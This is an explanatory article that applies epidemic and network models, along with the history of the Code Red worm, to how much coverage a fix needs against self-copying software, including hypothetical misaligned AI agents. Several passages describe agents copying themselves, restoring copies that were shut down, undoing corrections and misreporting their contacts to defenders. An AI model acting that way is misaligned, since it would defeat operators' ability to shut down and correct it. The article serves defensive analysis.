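# Why partial fixes fail against self-copying software, and when they succeed

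## How much of a self-copying population must be fixed

Self-copying software can put working copies of itself on other machines. The oldest kinds are computer viruses, which spread through the disks and files people exchange, and worms, which spread over a network without human help. A botnet is a set of infected machines that take orders from one controller. The two basic defenses against all of these are deleting copies and patching, which means installing an update that closes the flaw the software used to get in. Neither reaches every machine, so some copies survive and can copy themselves again. Since at least 1991, when Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published epidemic models of computer viruses, researchers have asked how many machines a fix must reach.

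The same question applies to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks on their own. Suppose a company has deployed many thousands of agents that turn out to be misaligned, meaning they pursue ends their operators did not intend, and that they can start new instances of themselves or restore ones that somebody has shut down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, model weights included, on other machines without human supervision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it rogue replication when the copies form a self-sustaining population that outlives its task and that no party has the authority to shut down. Once such copies sit on many machines, there is "no single off switch", as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*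 (2026) puts it, so the operator would have to fix the agents piecemeal and should expect to miss some. The same paper notes that the UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, so such a population is still hypothetical.

A host is any machine, device or agent installation on which a copy can run. The remainder is the set of copies still active after a fix. Reversal is the loss of the fix's gains, which can happen in two ways. The remainder can spread back to hosts that defenders have cleaned, as a worm does when it reinfects an unpatched machine. It can also change fixed hosts back, as when an operator installs a corrected version of an agent and another copy with access to that installation restores the old version.

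The coverage a fix needs depends on what it does to a host. Deleting copies once, deleting them continuously and making hosts resistant each require a different calculation, and these calculations don't all measure coverage over the same set of hosts.

### A model with two states

The simplest epidemic model that fits is the susceptible–infected–susceptible (SIS) model. Every host is either susceptible or infected, and a cleaned host immediately becomes susceptible again because cleaning confers no immunity. *Epidemics models in Networks* (Pereira, 2025) remarks that this describes computer viruses as well as it describes flu. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) gives the same model in everyday terms. Each day there is some probability that an infected machine passes the virus on (the virus's birth rate) and some probability that the machine's owner finds and removes it (its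 death rate).

Write I for the share of hosts that are infected, β for the rate at which one copy makes new copies when every host is open, and γ for the rate at which copies disappear. Only a fraction 1 − I of the hosts a copy meets are open, so

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI.

A copy lasts 1/γ on average and could make β/γ new copies in that time. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R0. If R0 is below 1, the infection dies out from any starting level. If it is above 1, even a tiny infection tends to grow, at first exponentially at rate β − γ and then more slowly as open hosts run short.

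The model assumes that every host is equally likely to contact every other host. Real networks have hubs and cliques, which can change the numbers considerably, but the reasoning is easier to follow without them.

### Deleting copies once

Suppose defenders delete the software from 99% of infected hosts in one sweep and then stop. The sweep doesn't change the infection rate β or the removal rate γ, so the remaining copies spread just as the original population did. Because log₂(100) is about 6.6, the population returns to its old size after about 6.6 doublings. A 90% sweep sets it back about 3.3 doublings, and a 99.9% sweep sets it back about 10. Going from 99% to 99.9% is probably the most expensive part of any clean-up, but it adds only about 3.3 doublings, the same as the easy first 90%.

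These figures hold while growth is unconstrained. In the SIS model, growth slows as fewer uninfected hosts remain. A population cut to 1% of its stable level takes 6.6 doubling times to reach half that level, then about as long again to come within 1% of the stable level.

The length of the delay depends on the doubling time. According to White and colleagues, the viruses of the early 1990s took months or years to become widespread, so a good sweep could have set them back by years. If the population doubles every day, the same sweep delays it by less than a week, and if it doubles every hour, it recovers overnight. *Fighting Computer Viruses* (Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues, 1997) predicted that software agents would soon send and open mail by themselves, and that viruses might then spread orders of magnitude faster because no person took part in the copying.

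The nearest thing to a natural experiment came in March 1992, when a virus called Michelangelo was due to overwrite hard disks on the 6th. The press forecast that millions of machines would be hit, and in some places people queued around the block for antivirus software. White and colleagues had incident records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. Reports rose sharply in the two weeks before the date as people found infections of every kind, including about three cases of Stoned, the most common virus at the time, for each case of Michelangelo. Reports then stayed below their earlier level for a few months before rising again, an effect White and colleagues describe as a temporary depletion.

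This isn't a clean test, because part of the dip came from people finding in March what they would otherwise have found in April, and the paper describes the later rise as "complicated". Still, the dip and later rise are roughly what one would expect from a burst of deletion that did not change the underlying rates.

### Deleting copies continuously

Now let the defenders keep going. On top of the losses γ that happen anyway, they remove a share c of the existing copies per unit of time. This share is the clearance rate, and the equation becomes

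dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − (γ + c)I.

A small infection shrinks only if c is larger than β − γ, the rate at which the infection would otherwise grow. So if a population grows by 10% a day, defenders must remove more than 10% of the existing copies every day until none are left, however many they have already deleted.

If removal falls short of that, the infection settles at a stable level. Setting dI/dt to zero in the original equation gives 1 − I = γ/β = 1/R0, and therefore

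endemic level = 1 − 1/R0.

When the number of infected hosts is stable, each copy replaces itself once. If a copy could make five new ones with every host open (R0 = 5), then only one host in five must be open. The other four are infected, so the endemic level is 80%.

Extra clearance lowers the endemic level because it lowers the effective reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes once defences are in place. This number is β/(γ + c), and it replaces R0 in the formula. Starting from R0 = 5, doubling the total rate of removal brings the effective number to 2.5 and the endemic level to 60%. Tripling the rate gives 40%, quadrupling it gives 20%, and at five times the original rate the infection can no longer sustain itself. Partial effort therefore helps, but when the extra clearance stops, the level climbs back to 80%.

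The simple model predicts the levels of real infections poorly. Kephart and colleagues point out that in this model, a virus should either die out or become almost universal, unless its birth and death rates are nearly equal. On the PCs they monitored, however, many viruses persisted for years on a small fraction of machines. They attribute part of the discrepancy to people sharing software within small groups, which slows the spread and lowers the plateau, but in their simulations it did not lower the plateau enough to match the data.

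The epidemic threshold, below which a virus dies out instead of spreading, has better support. Fewer than one in ten of the thousands of known DOS viruses appeared in any incident in IBM's sample, and *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many of them being below the threshold.

The more telling case came about by accident around 1992, when PC owners moved to Windows 3.1, which tended to crash when a file-infecting virus was present. People had to remove the virus to keep working, whether or not they knew they had one. This caused a large and permanent rise in the clearance rate, and file viruses collapsed. Jerusalem, one of the most prevalent viruses of 1990, caused five incidents in the whole IBM sample in 1994. Viruses that infect the start-up area of a disk mostly coexisted with Windows, so users were not forced to remove them, and by the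 second quarter of 1995 they accounted for nearly 90% of incidents. White and colleagues, who made antivirus software for a living, concluded that it had not played a major part in either trend. It had detected all the common viruses for years, but too few people were removing them fast enough.

### Making hosts resistant

Unlike deleting a copy, patching a host prevents later infection. Coverage now means the share of all vulnerable hosts that are patched, whether infected or not. If a share v of them resists completely, only 1 − v of each copy's targets can be infected, so each copy makes at most R0(1 − v) new copies. The infection declines when this number is below 1, so v must exceed 1 − 1/R0. In public health, this value is called the herd immunity threshold. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, trace it to work by Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975.

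The expression for the critical coverage is the same as the one for the endemic level because both describe the point at which a copy just replaces itself. Infected hosts block the copies at the endemic level, and patched hosts block them above the critical coverage.

Few fixes are perfect. Let the efficacy E be the fraction by which the fix cuts a host's chance of reinfection. A copy then makes R0(1 − vE) new copies, and the condition becomes

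critical coverage = (1 − 1/R0)/E.

This threshold is the same whether the fix works completely on a fraction E of hosts or partially on all of them. The required coverage can be 100% or more. At R0 = 5, a perfect fix must reach more than 80% of vulnerable hosts, and a fix with efficacy 0.9 must reach more than 89%. At efficacy 0.8, the required coverage is 100%, and even that leaves each copy replacing itself exactly once. Below 0.8, no coverage is sufficient. A fix with efficacy 0.7 on every host still leaves an effective reproduction number of 1.5 and, by the endemic formula, a third of all hosts infected at any time.

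| R0 | Perfect fix | Efficacy 0.9 | Efficacy 0.8 | Efficacy 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% | 83% | none sufficient |
| 5 | 80% | 89% | none sufficient | none sufficient |
| 10 | 90% | none sufficient | none sufficient | none sufficient |

Each entry is a share of all vulnerable hosts, and the fix must reach more than that share. The required share rises with R0. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* gives values for a perfect fix up to an R0 of 20, where 95% of a population must be immune.

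The share of infected machines that defenders have fixed is easily confused with the share of all vulnerable machines they have fixed, and the mistake is serious. Suppose an infection with R0 = 5 has reached 10% of vulnerable hosts, and defenders clean and patch 99% of the infected machines. They have patched only 9.9% of vulnerable hosts, so the effective reproduction number falls only from 5 to about 4.5, and the remaining 1% of copies will spread almost as fast as before. Like a one-off deletion, the cleanup sets the infection back by a little under seven doublings.

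A fix that unfixed copies can undo belongs in the low-efficacy columns, however well it works when first installed. Suppose a copy succeeds in changing back a fixed host one-fifth as often as it succeeds in taking over an open one. The fix then has an efficacy of 0.8, and against an R0 of 5 it fails at any coverage. Correcting a misaligned agent through something other agents can reach, such as a configuration file or stored instructions, has the same problem. The correction might work perfectly on each agent in isolation, but its efficacy in the population depends on how often uncorrected agents can undo it.

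Fixes can also lapse without any action by the unfixed hosts, as when somebody restores a machine from an old backup. If fixes lapse at a rate w and defenders apply them to unfixed hosts at a rate p, coverage settles at p/(p + w). To hold it above 1 − 1/R0, p must exceed w(R0 − 1). With R0 = 5, p must be more than four times w. Fine and colleagues make the equivalent point about vaccines, that waning immunity calls for higher coverage or regular boosters. The effort to eliminate polio in India, where the standard oral vaccine protected poorly, involved as many as 20 doses per child.

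"Herd Immunity": A Rough Guide also cautions against using the threshold as a target. It advises people who run vaccination programmes to aim for 100% coverage, knowing they will never reach it, and to hope that this clears whatever the real threshold is. Part of the reason is that coverage figures mislead. In the smallpox campaign, the same people often received several vaccinations while others were missed every time. Software updates plausibly follow the same pattern, with well-managed machines getting every patch promptly and forgotten ones getting none. An unpatched host that has escaped infection because its neighbours are patched is also still vulnerable, and a single stored copy, started up later, can infect it.

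### A handful of survivors

The equations so far treat the population as a continuous quantity, which is inaccurate when few copies are left. Three surviving copies might all disappear by chance before any of them spreads.

The probability is easy to derive if each copy acts independently, spreading at a constant rate β and disappearing at a constant rate γ. Let q be the chance that the line descending from one copy dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either its removal, with probability γ/(β + γ), or the making of a second copy, with probability β/(β + γ), after which both lines have to die out. So

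q = γ/(β + γ) + [β/(β + γ)]q²,

and for R0 above 1 the relevant solution is q = 1/R0. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* credits this result to Kendall. With n survivors the chance that all the lines die out is (1/R0)ⁿ, and Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, note that it holds for the SIS model among others, as long as open hosts are plentiful.

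With R0 = 5, a single survivor and its descendants die out 20% of the time. The chance of extinction falls to 4% with two survivors and 0.8% with three. A 99% sweep of 100,000 copies leaves 1,000 survivors, and their chance of extinction has about 700 zeros after the decimal point. For an even chance of extinction, the sweep would have to miss fewer than one copy on average out of the 100,000.

Luck matters more when some other measure has already pushed the effective reproduction number close to 1, but only if few copies survive. At 1.05, ten surviving copies die out with probability 0.61, while a hundred do so less than 1% of the time.

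### Copies that restore one another

The independence assumption fails if copies can restore each other. If any one of five copies can restore the other four, removing four has no lasting effect. Defenders must remove all five before any are restored. If each removal attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9, the probability of removing all five is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. With ten copies in the group the probability is 0.35, and with twenty it is 0.12.

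Across a thousand such groups of five, a sweep that removes 90% of the 5,000 copies leaves about 500 at first. Those survivors are spread across about 410 groups, each of which repairs itself to full strength, bringing the total back to about 2,050 copies. After repair, the sweep has therefore reduced the population by only 59%. To have a 95% chance of eliminating one group of five, defenders need a success rate of 99% per copy, and for a group of twenty they need 99.7%.

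Repeating a sweep helps if nothing changes between attempts. If each sweep has a 0.9 chance of fixing each copy, two independent sweeps eliminate a self-repairing group of five with probability 0.83, compared with 0.95 for five copies that cannot repair each other. This calculation assumes that the second sweep works as well as the first, which it may not against agents that have just survived one.

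Some experimental evidence suggests that language-model agents rebuild after losses. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes tests in which an agent had to keep a service available while an outside process kept terminating instances. In one run, the agent first added instances to the existing deployment, then created a separate backup deployment when that failed. In another, it kept requesting nine instances in the original deployment while the count fell. In both runs, one agent was restoring lost capacity as part of an assigned task, which is well short of a group of copies guarding each other. Still, the runs suggest that repair can appear without anyone designing it in.

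### Clean-up with a daily limit

In the SIS model, the clearance rate c is a share of existing copies, so defenders remove twice as many copies a day when there are twice as many to remove. Real teams can remove only a limited number each day. Suppose the limit is 1,000 copies a day and the population grows by 10% a day before removals. With N copies in existence, the daily change is 0.1N − 1,000, which is zero at N = 10,000. The population shrinks to zero if it starts below 10,000 and keeps growing if it starts above.

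A small difference in the starting population can decide whether the defenders succeed. They eliminate a population of 9,000 copies in about 24 days, but a population of 11,000 grows to nearly 20,000 in the same time, even with the defenders working at full capacity. As it grows, the share of copies they clear each day falls from 9% to 5%, so the population grows faster each day. Doubling the team's capacity raises the threshold from 10,000 copies to 20,000. An unopposed population growing at 10% a day doubles in just over a week, so starting a week earlier helps about as much as adding a second team.

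Whether an infection persists is therefore a separate question from whether it overwhelms its defenders. Thompson and colleagues illustrate the difference with the English village of Eyam, where plague killed some 250 of about 350 people in 1665–66. Models suggest that no more than around 30 were infected at any one time, a number that a small clinic might have coped with.

Epidemiologists have found the same abrupt threshold in far more detailed models. Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, simulated ten million people with a limit of 1,000 tests a day, plus contact tracing and quarantine. With R0 below about 2.5, these measures stopped the outbreak at very low numbers. Just above 2.5, they failed and roughly half the population caught the disease, with no intermediate outcomes. Once suspected cases outnumbered tests, infectious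 people waited longer for a result and infected more people, so the reproduction number rose and growth became faster than exponential. The jump remained even with ten times as many tests or a differently shaped network. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* identifies the same tipping point and a second, reached when undetected chains of infection grow faster than tracing can compensate for. Software copies that defenders don't know about would pose the same problem.

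Containment is harder when an infection reduces the capacity to fight it. *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics* (Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and colleagues, 2015) models a disease in which healthy individuals generate the budget that pays for treating the sick. If each treatment costs more than a critical amount, the budget runs out and infection jumps abruptly, in the simplest version to the entire population. If enough individuals are infected at the start, this can happen even where the disease would die out under unlimited treatment. The closest software parallel is a defence that runs on the machines or agents that the infection takes over.

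When control capacity is limited, the final level of infection can also depend on the initial level, which it does not in the plain SIS model. *Complex Dynamical Behaviour in an Epidemic Model with Control* (Vyska and Gilligan, 2016) found that such limits can produce several stable outcomes for the same disease and the same control effort. *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (2021) reports that when treatment capacity is small, an established epidemic can persist under conditions in which a new one could not start. Defenders who let a population become established may therefore need much more effort to remove it than they would have needed to keep it out.

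This is why a one-off deletion, which is no use on its own, can help a team that keeps removing copies afterwards. Scarselli and colleagues also simulated a 30-day lockdown on an outbreak that had already outgrown its testing capacity. When the lockdown was strong enough to bring cases back within that capacity, the outbreak stayed under control after the lockdown ended. A marginally weaker lockdown led to a second surge. Similarly, a team that can remove 1,000 copies a day cannot keep up with 500,000 copies growing at 10% a day. If a single coordinated sweep removes 99% of them, 5,000 are left, and the team can remove the rest in about eight days. If the sweep removes 97%, 15,000 are left, and the population is back at half a million in seven weeks.

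## How network structure changes the coverage needed

The critical coverage of 1 − 1/R0 assumes that every copy can reach every host equally easily, which is often untrue. An email worm reaches only the addresses it finds on a machine, and an AI agent can pass something on only to agents that read what it writes.

When hosts differ in how many others they can reach, the average number of contacts is a poor guide to the coverage needed. A host with ten times as many contacts as another is roughly ten times as likely to catch the infection, and it then exposes ten times as many others. Two networks with the same average can therefore need very different coverage, and which hosts get the fix also matters.

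### The eigenvalue threshold

Hosts can be modeled as points, with a link between any two that can infect each other. A copy spreads across each link at rate b, and the removal rate γ now includes deletions by defenders. The ratio r = b/γ is the number of new copies one copy could make across a single link in its lifetime. If every host has d links, R0 is d × r, and the infection dies out when r is below 1/d.

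Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, extended this rule to any pattern of links. They describe the network by a connection matrix, which has a row and a column for every host, a 1 where two hosts share a link and a 0 everywhere else. The infection dies out if

r < 1/λ₁,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. In words, λ₁ is the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each extra step. Since a copy crosses each link r times on average, the infection multiplies by about rλ₁ per step. This product takes the place of R0.

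A small star network shows the difference. One hub links to 100 outer hosts, which have no other links. There are 100 one-step routes from the hub, and also 100 two-step routes, because the second step always returns to the hub. There are 10,000 routes of three steps and 10,000 of four. The number grows a hundredfold every two steps, or tenfold per step on average, so λ₁ is 10, which is the square root of the number of outer hosts, as in any star. The real threshold is r = 0.1, well below the estimate of about 0.5 based on the average of just under two links per host.

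If r = 0.2, the infection can spread even though the average gives an R0 of about 0.4, which predicts that it will die out without any fix. A copy on the hub could make 20 copies on the outer hosts, and each of those could send 0.2 copies back, so a round trip multiplies the infection by up to four. Fixing the hub stops the spread completely. Defenders who fix outer hosts instead need to reach more than 75 of the 100.

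Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, showed that the same eigenvalue sets the threshold in a wide range of epidemic models. In one of these models, hosts gain protection at random and later lose it. If a share v of hosts is protected at any given time, the product becomes rλ₁(1 − v), so the critical coverage is 1 − 1/(rλ₁). The table applies this formula to the networks that Chakrabarti and colleagues measured. In each row, r is set so that the average number of links gives R0 = 2, for which the simple formula requires 50% coverage.

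| Network | Hosts | Average links per host | Largest eigenvalue | Critical coverage at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 256 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 56% |
| Email within a research institution | 1,049 | 70.6 | 83.5 | 58% |
| Artificial network with hubs | 3,000 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 83% |
| Enron email | 33,696 | 21.5 | 118.4 | 91% |
| Map of Internet networks | 11,461 | 5.7 | 75.2 | 96% |
| Star | 10,001 | 2.0 | 100 | 99% |

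In simulations on all six networks, Chakrabarti and colleagues found that infections died out when rλ₁ was below 1 and survived when it was above 1. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* still defines the threshold by this rule in 2026, but the rule is an approximation. According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014), the exact threshold can be higher than 1/λ₁ but never lower, so defenders who get r below 1/λ₁ are safe, though they may have done more than they needed to.

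The eigenvalue threshold can be far below the actual one. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié consider a ring in which each host has two neighbours and cleaned hosts become immune. The eigenvalue is 2, so the eigenvalue test no longer rules out an epidemic once the chance of infecting a neighbour exceeds one half. But the infection stays small at any chance below 100%, because it can spread in only two directions and stops in each the first time it fails to infect the next host.

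### Networks with a vanishing threshold

In a scale-free network, most hosts have a few links and a few hubs have very many. The share of hosts with k links is proportional to k raised to a power, usually between −2 and −3. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, simulated the SIS model on such networks with up to 8.5 million hosts and an average of six links each. They found no threshold, because the infection persisted however small r was if the network was large enough.

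The more links a host has, the more likely a randomly chosen link is to lead to it. If k is the number of links a host has, and ⟨k⟩ and ⟨k²⟩ are the averages of k and k² over all hosts, then the host at the end of a randomly chosen link has ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links on average. The threshold is the inverse of that, r = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. As a scale-free network grows, its largest hubs gain links, so ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit while ⟨k⟩ barely changes. The threshold therefore tends to zero.

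An infection can persist in such a network without being common. In the simulated networks, the long-run share of infected nodes was about 2e^(−1/(3r)) for small r, which is 7% at r = 0.1 and 0.25% at r = 0.05. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani suggested that this could explain the rare but persistent viruses in IBM's records. They also analyzed 814 viruses reported to the magazine Virus Bulletin between 1996 and 2000. Some types had a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months, although antivirus software that could remove a new virus usually appeared within days or weeks.

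When the threshold is zero, any positive r is enough to sustain the infection. Random coverage v reduces r to r(1 − v), so defenders who fix hosts at random must fix all of them to end it. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, compared two kinds of network, both with an average of six links per host and r = 0.25. Where hosts had similar numbers of links, the infection disappeared once 38.5% of them were immune, not far from the 33% that the simple formula gives. In the scale-free network, the infection declined slowly as random coverage rose, and if the network was large enough, only 100% coverage eliminated it.

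Real networks are finite, however, and every finite network has a threshold above zero. For the simulated scale-free networks, the 2002 paper's approximation of the threshold is about 2/(3 ln N), where N is the number of hosts. At r = 0.25, that makes the critical random coverage 71% for ten thousand hosts, 81% for a million and 87% for a billion. The claim that random fixing can never work is therefore true only for an infinite network. In practice, hubs raise the required coverage from about a third of hosts to about four-fifths.

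Those percentages are probably too low. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, traced the vanishing threshold to the largest hub. The hub and its neighbours form a star that can keep an infection going by itself. In a network of a million hosts built this way, the largest hub has about 3,000 links, enough to sustain an infection at any r above 0.018, compared with 0.048 under the earlier formula. Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, extended the result to any network where the share of highly connected hosts falls more slowly than exponentially, so it doesn't depend on an exact power law.

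Eguíluz and Klemm, however, found in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* that tight local clusters, which purely random wiring lacks, can protect a scale-free network and restore a threshold. They applied this to the Internet, but clustering doesn't seem to have helped much on the Internet map in the table. Its eigenvalue is 13 times its average number of links, and in Chakrabarti and colleagues' simulations the infection took hold at the low threshold this implies.

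### Fixing the hubs first

Defenders can also take advantage of hubs by fixing the hosts with the most links first, a strategy called targeted immunisation. In simulations of the same scale-free network, with r still at 0.25, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that this eliminated the infection at about 16% coverage. Their approximate formula for very large networks gives only 7%, so the simulated figure is safer to use. On a real map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, immunising 25% of nodes at random cut the infection level by less than half, while targeting a very small share eliminated it. Where hosts had similar numbers of links, targeting worked no better than choosing at random.

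The number of links isn't always the best guide to which host to fix. Chakrabarti and colleagues recommend choosing the hosts whose removal lowers the eigenvalue most, and illustrate this with two tight groups joined by a single host. Immunising the bridging host lowers the eigenvalue about twice as much as immunising a member of either group, even though the group members have more links. Both reductions are less than 1% of the eigenvalue, however, so the example supports the principle but is weak evidence of a practical gain.

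Finding the hubs is a bigger difficulty. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that targeting them works best with a map of the whole network, which defenders rarely have.

Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003), in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed a way around this called acquaintance immunisation. Defenders pick a random host, then fix one of its contacts, also chosen at random. A host with many links is a contact of many others, so this procedure finds hubs even when nobody knows where they are. In the star of 101 hosts, fixing a random host has a 1 in 101 chance of fixing the hub, while fixing a random host's contact has a 100 in 101 chance.

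In simulations of scale-free networks with a million hosts, Cohen and colleagues found that acquaintance immunisation needed about 25% coverage, while random immunisation needed nearly 100%. These figures are for stopping an infection that crosses every link it meets, which is a stricter test than the one behind the 16% for targeting. Less contagious infections can be stopped with lower coverage. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) puts the requirement at 20–25% and confirms that full targeting needs less.

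The method requires fewer fixes but can take many queries. For one typical scale-free network, Cohen and colleagues calculate that the number of queries must be about 81% of the number of hosts, or about 40% if each host names more than one contact. They assume queries take little effort. They also expect people to report their contacts fairly honestly, since an unprotected contact is a danger to them. A misaligned agent would have an incentive to misreport its contacts, so defenders should get them from logs that it cannot edit.

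### Which network the infection uses

A machine belongs to many networks at once, and the way the software spreads determines which one matters. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues (2004), in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, used this point to challenge the case for targeting. A worm that scans random Internet addresses spreads regardless of who emails whom or which machines have many physical connections. Inside a company, almost any machine can contact any other, so the network is close to complete, λ₁ is about the number of hosts, and the well-mixed formulas apply almost unchanged. There are no hubs, so defenders have to reach the full 1 − 1/R0 of vulnerable hosts.

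Email worms follow social links, but researchers disagree about how those links are structured. In *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002) reconstructed the address-book network of 16,881 users at a large university. The network had hubs but was not scale-free. If every recipient became infected, an outbreak could reach about 54% of users. Protecting users at random reduced that share only slowly, while protecting the 10% with the largest address books made outbreaks negligible.

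Newman and colleagues considered this promising. Two years later, in the Balthrop paper, the same three researchers and a colleague judged that 10% of users was probably too many for targeting to be effective. They also found that targeting would have had to cover about 87% of users in the email traffic of a large corporate department. In contrast, *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* reports a scale-free traffic network. *Email Worm Modeling and Defense* objects that the university study left out mailing lists, which add many links, and that most email worms collect addresses from the whole machine. An email worm therefore probably spreads over a network with hubs, but targeting could need to cover anywhere from a tenth of users to most of them.

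Balthrop and colleagues warn that if defenders protected the hubs of one network, attackers could rewrite the worm to spread over another. They prefer throttling, which limits how many new machines a host may contact in a given time. Throttling lowers r on every link, so it helps whatever the network's structure. The Nimda worm tried about 400 new machines a second, while ordinary use rarely involves more than one new web server a second. A limit of one new machine a second would therefore slow the worm about 400-fold and hardly affect ordinary use. Throttling only delays the spread, and it works less well if many hosts don't have it.

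For AI agents, the network depends on what they read. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) estimates an agent's reproduction number as the number of agents that read a channel multiplied by the chance that each reader picks up the harmful content and passes it on. If every agent reads every post on a shared forum, the network is complete, as it is for an address-scanning worm, and no agent is a better target for a fix than any other. Private messages between agents form a sparser network that may have hubs, such as a coordinating agent that exchanges messages with all the others.

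A package registry, from which agents download software that other agents may have published, is closer to a star. If 10,000 agents both publish to it and install from it, λ₁ is about 100, and the infection can sustain itself even if r is only slightly above 0.01. But defenders know where the hub is, and blocking the harmful package there cuts every route through the registry, which fixing a few thousand agents at random would not do. The block has to be an immunising fix, however. If defenders only delete the package, any agent that still carries a copy can publish it again, and agents that also message each other directly can keep spreading the infection without the registry.

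## Code Red and Blaster: worms that outran patching

Restarting a machine removed the Code Red worm of 2001, which ran only in memory, but the machine stayed open to reinfection until somebody installed a patch. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) recounts that a security company announced the flaw, in Microsoft's web server software, on 18 June, and that Microsoft released the patch on 26 June. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July, 16 days after the patch, and spread slowly because a bug made every copy probe the same list of addresses. A version without the bug began to spread on 19 July and infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute.

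Moore and colleagues measured Code Red's spread by monitoring a large block of unused Internet addresses, where little arrives except random probes. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, estimated its growth rate from one organisation's traffic records. Early on, each compromised server infected about 1.8 others an hour, so the number of infected servers doubled every 23 minutes.

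Deleting copies achieves little against a worm that fast. If owners had cleared the worm by restarting their machines once a day on average, each copy could still have made about 43 new ones, and a perfect patch would have had to reach 98% of all vulnerable hosts to stop the spread. On 19 July so many infected machines were probing for others to infect that many computers caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

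### The pause and the restart

Each month, Code Red spread from the 1st to the 19th, flooded the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay idle. At midnight UTC on 20 July, nearly every copy stopped spreading, which gave defenders twelve days to patch before the next cycle began on 1 August.

Every day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested a random 10,000 of the addresses that Code Red had infected on 19 July. The patched share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day for the rest of the month, despite national news coverage and public predictions that the worm would return. It was 32% when the worm returned, and only then climbed to 64%. The sample covers only machines infected on 19 July, but the worm had infected most vulnerable machines by then, so the shares should be close to those for all vulnerable machines.

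On 26 July, CERT/CC (2001), a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had predicted the restart. Some infected machines had wrongly set clocks, so their copies of the worm would still be spreading on 1 August, when the other machines could be infected again. Staniford and colleagues also attribute the restart to wrong clocks, and Paxson (2005), in *Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms*, remarks that one such machine would have been enough. By the end of 1 August, Moore and colleagues had counted about 275,000 infected addresses.

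The timing supports this explanation. According to CERT/CC, analysts disagreed about what infected machines would do when the month changed, so thousands of idle copies might have resumed spreading at once. Staniford and colleagues put the growth rate on 1 August at about 0.7 new infections per copy per hour. At that rate, 10,000 copies restarting at midnight would have infected half of the 275,000 machines in under five hours, while a single copy would have needed about 18. New infections usually peak near the halfway point, and they peaked about 15 hours after midnight. This suggests that the spread restarted from around ten machines, although the estimate is very sensitive to the growth rate. If it is roughly right, the pause had stopped more than 99.99% of copies and set the worm back by about 15 hours.

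The number of hosts protected by then is less certain. Staniford and colleagues inferred from the lower growth rate that slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems had been fixed, compared with 32% in the survey. The two figures measure different things, because the worm's growth could also slow without patching. Some Internet providers had blocked its traffic, and some owners had probably switched off the web server. Together with patching, these measures lengthened the doubling time from 23 minutes to about an hour, which was nowhere near enough to stop the worm.

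Patching lagged partly because many owners did not know they had anything to patch. The number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time each day and fell as offices closed. Real web servers run all night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office desktops running web servers that their users had not asked for. Patching also varied by country. On 14 August the patched share was 66% in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but 20% in South Korea and 13% in China.

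### Blocking the worm in the network

If owners take weeks to patch and a worm spreads in hours, someone else has to contain the worm in the meantime. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) studied how well network filters could do this. They noted that most hosts hit by Code Red took about sixteen days to remove the flaw, and that even a team of motivated specialists would need at least a day to produce and distribute a cure. They therefore judged each defence by how many hosts the worm had infected after 24 hours.

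Their simulated worm had 360,000 vulnerable hosts to find among 4.3 billion possible Internet addresses, and each copy probed ten random addresses a second. Because a few lucky hits early on can speed up an outbreak, they ran every set-up at least 100 times and reported the infection level that 95% of runs stayed below. After four hours without defences, the average run had infected 55% of vulnerable hosts, but the reported figure was 80%.

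"Internet Quarantine" compared two defences, first assuming that every host took part. With address blocking, hosts ignore all traffic from a machine once it has been identified as infected. With content filtering, they discard any message that matches a known signature of the worm, whichever machine sends it. Keeping the worm below 1% of hosts required a reaction time of less than 20 minutes for address blocking, but two hours was enough for content filtering.

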